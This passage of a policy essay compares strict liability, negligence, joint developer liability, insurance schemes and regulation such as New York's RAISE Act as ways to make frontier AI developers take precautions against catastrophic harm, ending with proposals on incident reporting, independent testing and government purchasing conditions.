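Under the bill, victims would not have to find a mistake in systems they cannot inspect. But the developer would have no more money to pay them, and for the largest disasters the bill could weaken its incentive to be careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but earns more profit. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it may as well take the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful and owed nothing.

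The same effect appears in the $2 billion example. The precaution halves the developer's expected bill under strict liability, but removes it altogether under negligence if courts reliably recognise the precaution as reasonable care. The developer would then adopt it with a little over $200 billion in assets instead of $400 billion. However, courts may not recognise the right precaution in a field where experts still disagree about what works.

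Strict liability is therefore most useful for accidents that are serious but that the developer can still pay for. The bill covers many of these, since its threshold for property damage is $1 billion. For a trillion-dollar disaster, negligence probably gives developers a better incentive to take care. The bill would still allow negligence claims, but this would not restore that incentive, because a careful developer would still be liable for all the damage under the strict rule.

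A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly cover catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. Five developers with $100 billion each would have $500 billion at stake, and the $2 billion precaution would reduce their combined expected liability by $2.5 billion. They would therefore have a reason to insist that each developer take it, though each might leave the checking to the other four.

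Insurance could add money to pay claims, and insurers could inspect the developer. In the same example, the developer would need more than $300 billion of cover on top of its own assets before the precaution paid for itself, and the insurer would have to reduce the premium to match the lower risk. Insurers may be unwilling to provide that much cover. The developer would also have little reason to insure against claims that nobody could bring, so the Institute for Law & AI's comments, published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), say insurance probably will not work without liability.

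Experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that companies often kept attacks secret, so insurers did not know how common or costly they were. Many insurers relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, which gave customers little reward for improving their security. After ransomware surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive and credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers can probably spread a safeguard that is widely known to work, but nobody has yet found an equally simple one for containing AI agents.

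*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a narrower scheme. The government would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they owned together. Developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, but the design addresses a real problem in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff say that cyber insurers kept their inspections light for fear of losing customers, and a sole insurer would not have that worry. It would still need data on AI accidents, and few laws require developers to report them.

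Neither fix does much to encourage research that benefits everyone. A developer that discovers a better way to control AI agents pays for all the research, while its rivals can copy the published result. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a supporter of liability concedes that lawsuits alone cannot solve this problem.

### When civil regulation is also a poor tool

Even regulation can fall well short of what these risks require. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, criticised an early version of New York's frontier law for requiring "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" risk, although experts had not agreed what those protections were. In Frazier's view, the attorney general's office might lack technical staff and pursue small laboratories because they were easier to beat. A $10 million fine could threaten a small laboratory but would have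 little effect on a large one. Frazier also doubted that there were enough qualified auditors and feared that companies would produce long reports instead of safer models.

New York has since dropped the audit and limited the law to large developers, which answers part of this criticism. It has also cut the maximum fine, which strengthens the complaint about weak penalties. Vague standards are also a problem in court, where a judge deciding whether a developer took "reasonable care" faces the same disagreement among experts. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that judges without technical training could shape the industry in unintended ways.

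An agency can also come to serve the companies it regulates. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is less likely to happen to courts, because many judges in different states decide the cases. But courts are often slower. A case can take years to reach judgment, and most viable claims settle before then, so judges get few chances to say what the law requires.

In Shavell's model, even an honest and competent regulator has to set one standard for all companies if it cannot tell which are the most dangerous. That standard will be too strict for some and too lax for others. The usual solution is to set a minimum through regulation and use the threat of lawsuits to push the riskier companies beyond it. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without lawsuits.

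The model has an exception. If a company's assets are small enough compared with the harm, or its chance of being sued is low enough, liability does not push any company to do more than regulation requires, so safety precautions depend on regulation alone. The worst AI disasters come close to this case. For ordinary harm to users, a light rule and active courts may be enough.

### Combinations that repair a weakness

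Lawsuits need evidence that developers hold, such as the list of incidents California has asked OpenAI for. A law requiring every developer to report incidents in a common format would supply that evidence. The reports would also give insurers and regulators the kind of incident data that Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers lacked for two decades.

A duty to report dangers is not enough if a company can avoid it by not looking for them. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that wrongfully injures someone should pay extra if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of danger. This would give developers a financial reason to look, but the penalty would come only after someone was hurt and would work only if the developer could pay it. For the largest risks, a legislature would have to require tests and give independent inspectors access to the tests before an accident.

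Safety rules also make negligence cases easier to win. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat breaking such a rule as strong evidence of carelessness. Following the rule does not usually protect a company that should have done more. A law requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests would therefore help victims sue if a system escaped, as well as helping the regulator.

Government purchasing could spread a good state rule beyond that state. A federal agency could ask each of its AI suppliers for the kind of audit that Illinois will require, and have the auditor examine how the supplier contains its models and protects their weights. This condition would not apply to developers that sell nothing to the government, so it could not replace a law that covered every developer.
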